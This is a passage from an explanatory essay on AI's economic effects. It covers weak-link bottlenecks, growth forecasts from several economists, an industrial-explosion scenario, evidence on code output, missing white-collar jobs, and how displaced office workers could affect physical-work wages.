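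More generally, at an elasticity of 0.5, suppose machines can do some share of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the remaining tasks. The ceiling on output is then 1 ÷ (share of tasks remaining)²:

- 4 times the starting level if machines do half of all tasks
- 100 times if they do 90 per cent
- 10,000 times if they do 99 per cent

Weak links can hold output back for a long time and then let it rise very quickly. Charles Jones of Stanford makes this point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), arguing that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links.

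Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even though they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can badly damage the whole chain. In the example, multiplying computer work by 100 raises output by 98 per cent. Cutting computer work to a tenth, as a very large cyberattack might, reduces output to 2 ÷ (10 + 1), or 0.18, a fall of 82 per cent. One threat Jones describes is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Slow economic growth is therefore no evidence that AI couldn't cause a catastrophe.

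### Forecasts of growth

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would take on within ten years by the average saving in cost:

4.6 per cent × 14.4 per cent ≈ 0.66 per cent

This is a rise in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. It comes to less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel replied the same year that other reasonable choices of data gave 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

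Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. His figures for savings came from experiments with early language models, before agents could complete long tasks on their own. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 allow a similar sum. If AI does 1.4 per cent of work and saves about a third of the cost, and wages make up 60 per cent of the economy, the gain since 2024 is

0.6 × 0.014 × 0.33 ≈ 0.3 per cent

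That is almost half of the most Acemoglu expected in a decade, and it took about two years. But it is an estimate based on how much people use AI, and it is too small to detect in national statistics.

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on history. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. Machines improve faster than people do, so the main benefit of automation comes from moving more tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year, and they admit this was a "heroic measurement".

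They then simulate the future with an elasticity below 1. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, though even that takes more than three decades. Infinite income is impossible, so this result is best read as a sign that the model's bottlenecks have disappeared.

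Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Growth forecasts also depend on how soon automation comes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti's historical data can't show which forecast is right, since they come from decades in which no machine could do most office work.

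Epoch AI forecasts what would happen if AI could do all remote work. In its most pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5, the US economy about doubles. If remote work is 34 per cent of the total, an unlimited supply of it raises output to 1 ÷ 0.66, or 1.52 times the starting level. Epoch AI also assumes that half the displaced workers switch to work that people must do in person. This adds 26 per cent to the labour available for that work and brings output to about 1.9 times the starting level. With an elasticity of 10, which the forecast's author thinks more realistic, the economy grows more than tenfold.

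Both cases assume 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, including tens of billions of digital ones. Today's chips could support perhaps tens of millions of digital workers. Doubling the economy over ten years would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year, compared with only 2.3 per cent over 30 years.

Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030, and set out three scenarios without saying how likely each one is.

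| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

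All three scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5, so weak links strongly limit output even in the extreme one. That scenario shows that growth can still be very fast for a few years, while the economy is well below the ceiling on output. But 15 per cent growth would require AI's share of work to rise from 1.4 to 30 per cent in three and a half years, which won't happen if AI spreads through firms as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

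Faster research adds little in any of these scenarios, because scientists still need physical experiments, as Kevin Kelly argued in 2008. Korinek and colleagues consider this small effect a lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development.

### Raising the limit on physical work

All these forecasts would be too low if AI greatly increased the amount of physical work that people and machines can do. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe how this might happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs factories where robots build more robots, and finally uses tiny machines that can build almost anything. They expect this to start later and move more slowly than improvements in AI itself, because building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

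In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which requires no advance in robotics. An AI could plan a building site so that nobody waits for materials, or guide a novice through a repair using a camera and earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that AI direction could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the worked example, with C at 100, raising P from 1 to 10 would increase output from 1.98 to about 18, while raising P to 1.5 would increase it only to about 3.

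A tenfold increase seems too high for this stage. In most manual jobs the best worker isn't ten times as fast as the average one, and good advice doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Most of the increase would have to come from more machines and better designs, which take time to build and test. A smaller gain is quite plausible, and even a 50% increase would matter a great deal if physical work were the main bottleneck.

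The later stages depend on robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, compared with decades today. The estimate is based on US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The essay argues that an AI able to do mental work could do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, a post on LessWrong, treats this as unresolved and asks whether people would know which machines to build in place of human workers.

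The yearly doubling would begin only once automation was complete. Robots are still unreliable at unfamiliar tasks, and most cost too much to replace workers. This makes a fully automated economy unlikely by 2036, though workers directed by AI and specialised robots could make physical work less of a limit well before then.

### More code, but not much more software

Studies of single tasks usually find that AI makes people 15 to 50 per cent more productive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how much of such a gain reaches the finished product by following more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier.

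Programmers who used every generation of AI tools, including agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before and made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, new apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

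Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage of making software. This is good evidence that weak links exist, but the ones here do not involve physical work. People still checked code, decided what to release and found customers, mostly at a computer. AI could do more of the checking without a body, so better models might ease that constraint quite soon, though customers' limited attention is harder to change.

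The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It also can't show what would happen in other industries. Software makes up only about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

### The missing white-collar jobs

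The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing at their 2005–19 pace, according to a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number of white-collar jobs at about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than laid workers off.

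This pattern is consistent with AI replacing computer work and leaving physical work alone, but the report cautions that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, making it more expensive for firms to expand. Many firms had also hired far more office staff during the pandemic than they turned out to need.

The timing supports their caution. By April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, few firms could have replaced office staff with AI. Other causes must therefore explain much of the early decline, though AI could have prevented a recovery since then.

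Advertisements for entry-level jobs are somewhat better evidence that AI is reducing hiring. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed across the economy as a whole. AI could be the cause, because beginners often do the routine tasks it does best. But technology companies, which use AI heavily, also hired unusually many people in 2021, so the end of that hiring boom could produce a similar pattern.

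Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted". They say this is consistent with the effects staying small or with large effects having only just begun. In their model the scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so today's employment figures can't show which one is coming.

### What office workers would do to physical wages

If office workers lose their jobs and look for physical ones, they could push down wages there. But AI could also make physical workers more valuable, because a firm with cheap designs, plans and paperwork has more use for people who can build things. The formula from the worked example shows how these effects compete. Economists expect competition to bring a wage close to what one more worker would add to output, and for physical work in that formula this is

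wage = 2 × (C ÷ (C + P))²

When computer work (C) and physical work (P) both equal 1, the physical wage is 0.5. Suppose AI replaces half the office workers, does only the work they did, and the replaced workers all take physical jobs. C stays at 1, P rises to 1.5, and the wage falls 36 per cent to 0.32. If AI instead raises C to 100 and every office worker takes a physical job, P rises to 2 and the wage rises to 1.92, almost four times the original. In this example, physical wages rise only if computer work grows faster than the number of physical workers.

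The greatest danger to physical workers therefore comes from AI that is just good enough to replace office staff but adds little to what firms produce. Korinek and colleagues find that wages outside the cognitive occupations rise in all three of their scenarios, by up to a third. Their result depends partly on how easily firms can get equipment and buildings. When they assume that these are much harder to get, the average wage across all jobs in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 per cent higher.

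Physical work limits output in the extreme scenario, but it doesn't protect most office workers from losses, even though physical jobs are plentiful and well paid. Office workers' wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and 17.9 per cent of office workers are unemployed. If wages could adjust at once, only 2.6 per cent would be unemployed, but office workers' pay would be 42 per cent lower. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while the income of people who own capital, such as shares and data centres, rises by 81 per cent.

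The model also leaves out some of the harm, because it assumes that an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage and that falling incomes don't reduce firms' sales. Blair Fix doubted that mass replacement could last because he expected falling incomes to reduce sales.

Changing occupation is hard. In the 2010s, only about 10 per cent of unemployed managers and professionals who found work took a job outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28 per cent of sales and office workers. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

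These barriers would probably protect some physical workers more than others. Electricians and nurses need licences, so their wages could rise for years before many newcomers qualified. Former office workers could much more easily become couriers, cleaners or warehouse staff, where they would compete with people who already earn little. Wages in these jobs could fall even if the average wage for physical work rose.

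Some evidence suggests that demand is currently strong for workers without degrees, many of whom do physical work. The Burning Glass Institute lists a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* headline that describes their job market as one of the best in years. But current demand is weak evidence of what would happen if millions of office workers began competing for the same jobs.

AI could also lower the value of experience in physical jobs. If AI guidance through an earpiece and camera let a novice do most of what a skilled mechanic can do, garages could hire more novices, and the mechanic's pay might fall even while demand for repairs grew. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could therefore make the economy richer while lowering the pay of some of the skilled manual workers whom AI's lack of a body seems to protect.

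Robots would eventually set an upper limit on wages for physical work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a distant future in which computers and the machines they run can do all economically valuable work. In that future, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. A similar limit applies to any single job once a robot can do it reliably, because a firm has little reason to pay a packer, for example, much more than a packing robot would cost. Robots that could replace cleaners and dishwashers still cost several times as much as the workers do, so those workers' wages are much further below the limit. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out of their model, which is largely why it stops at 2030.
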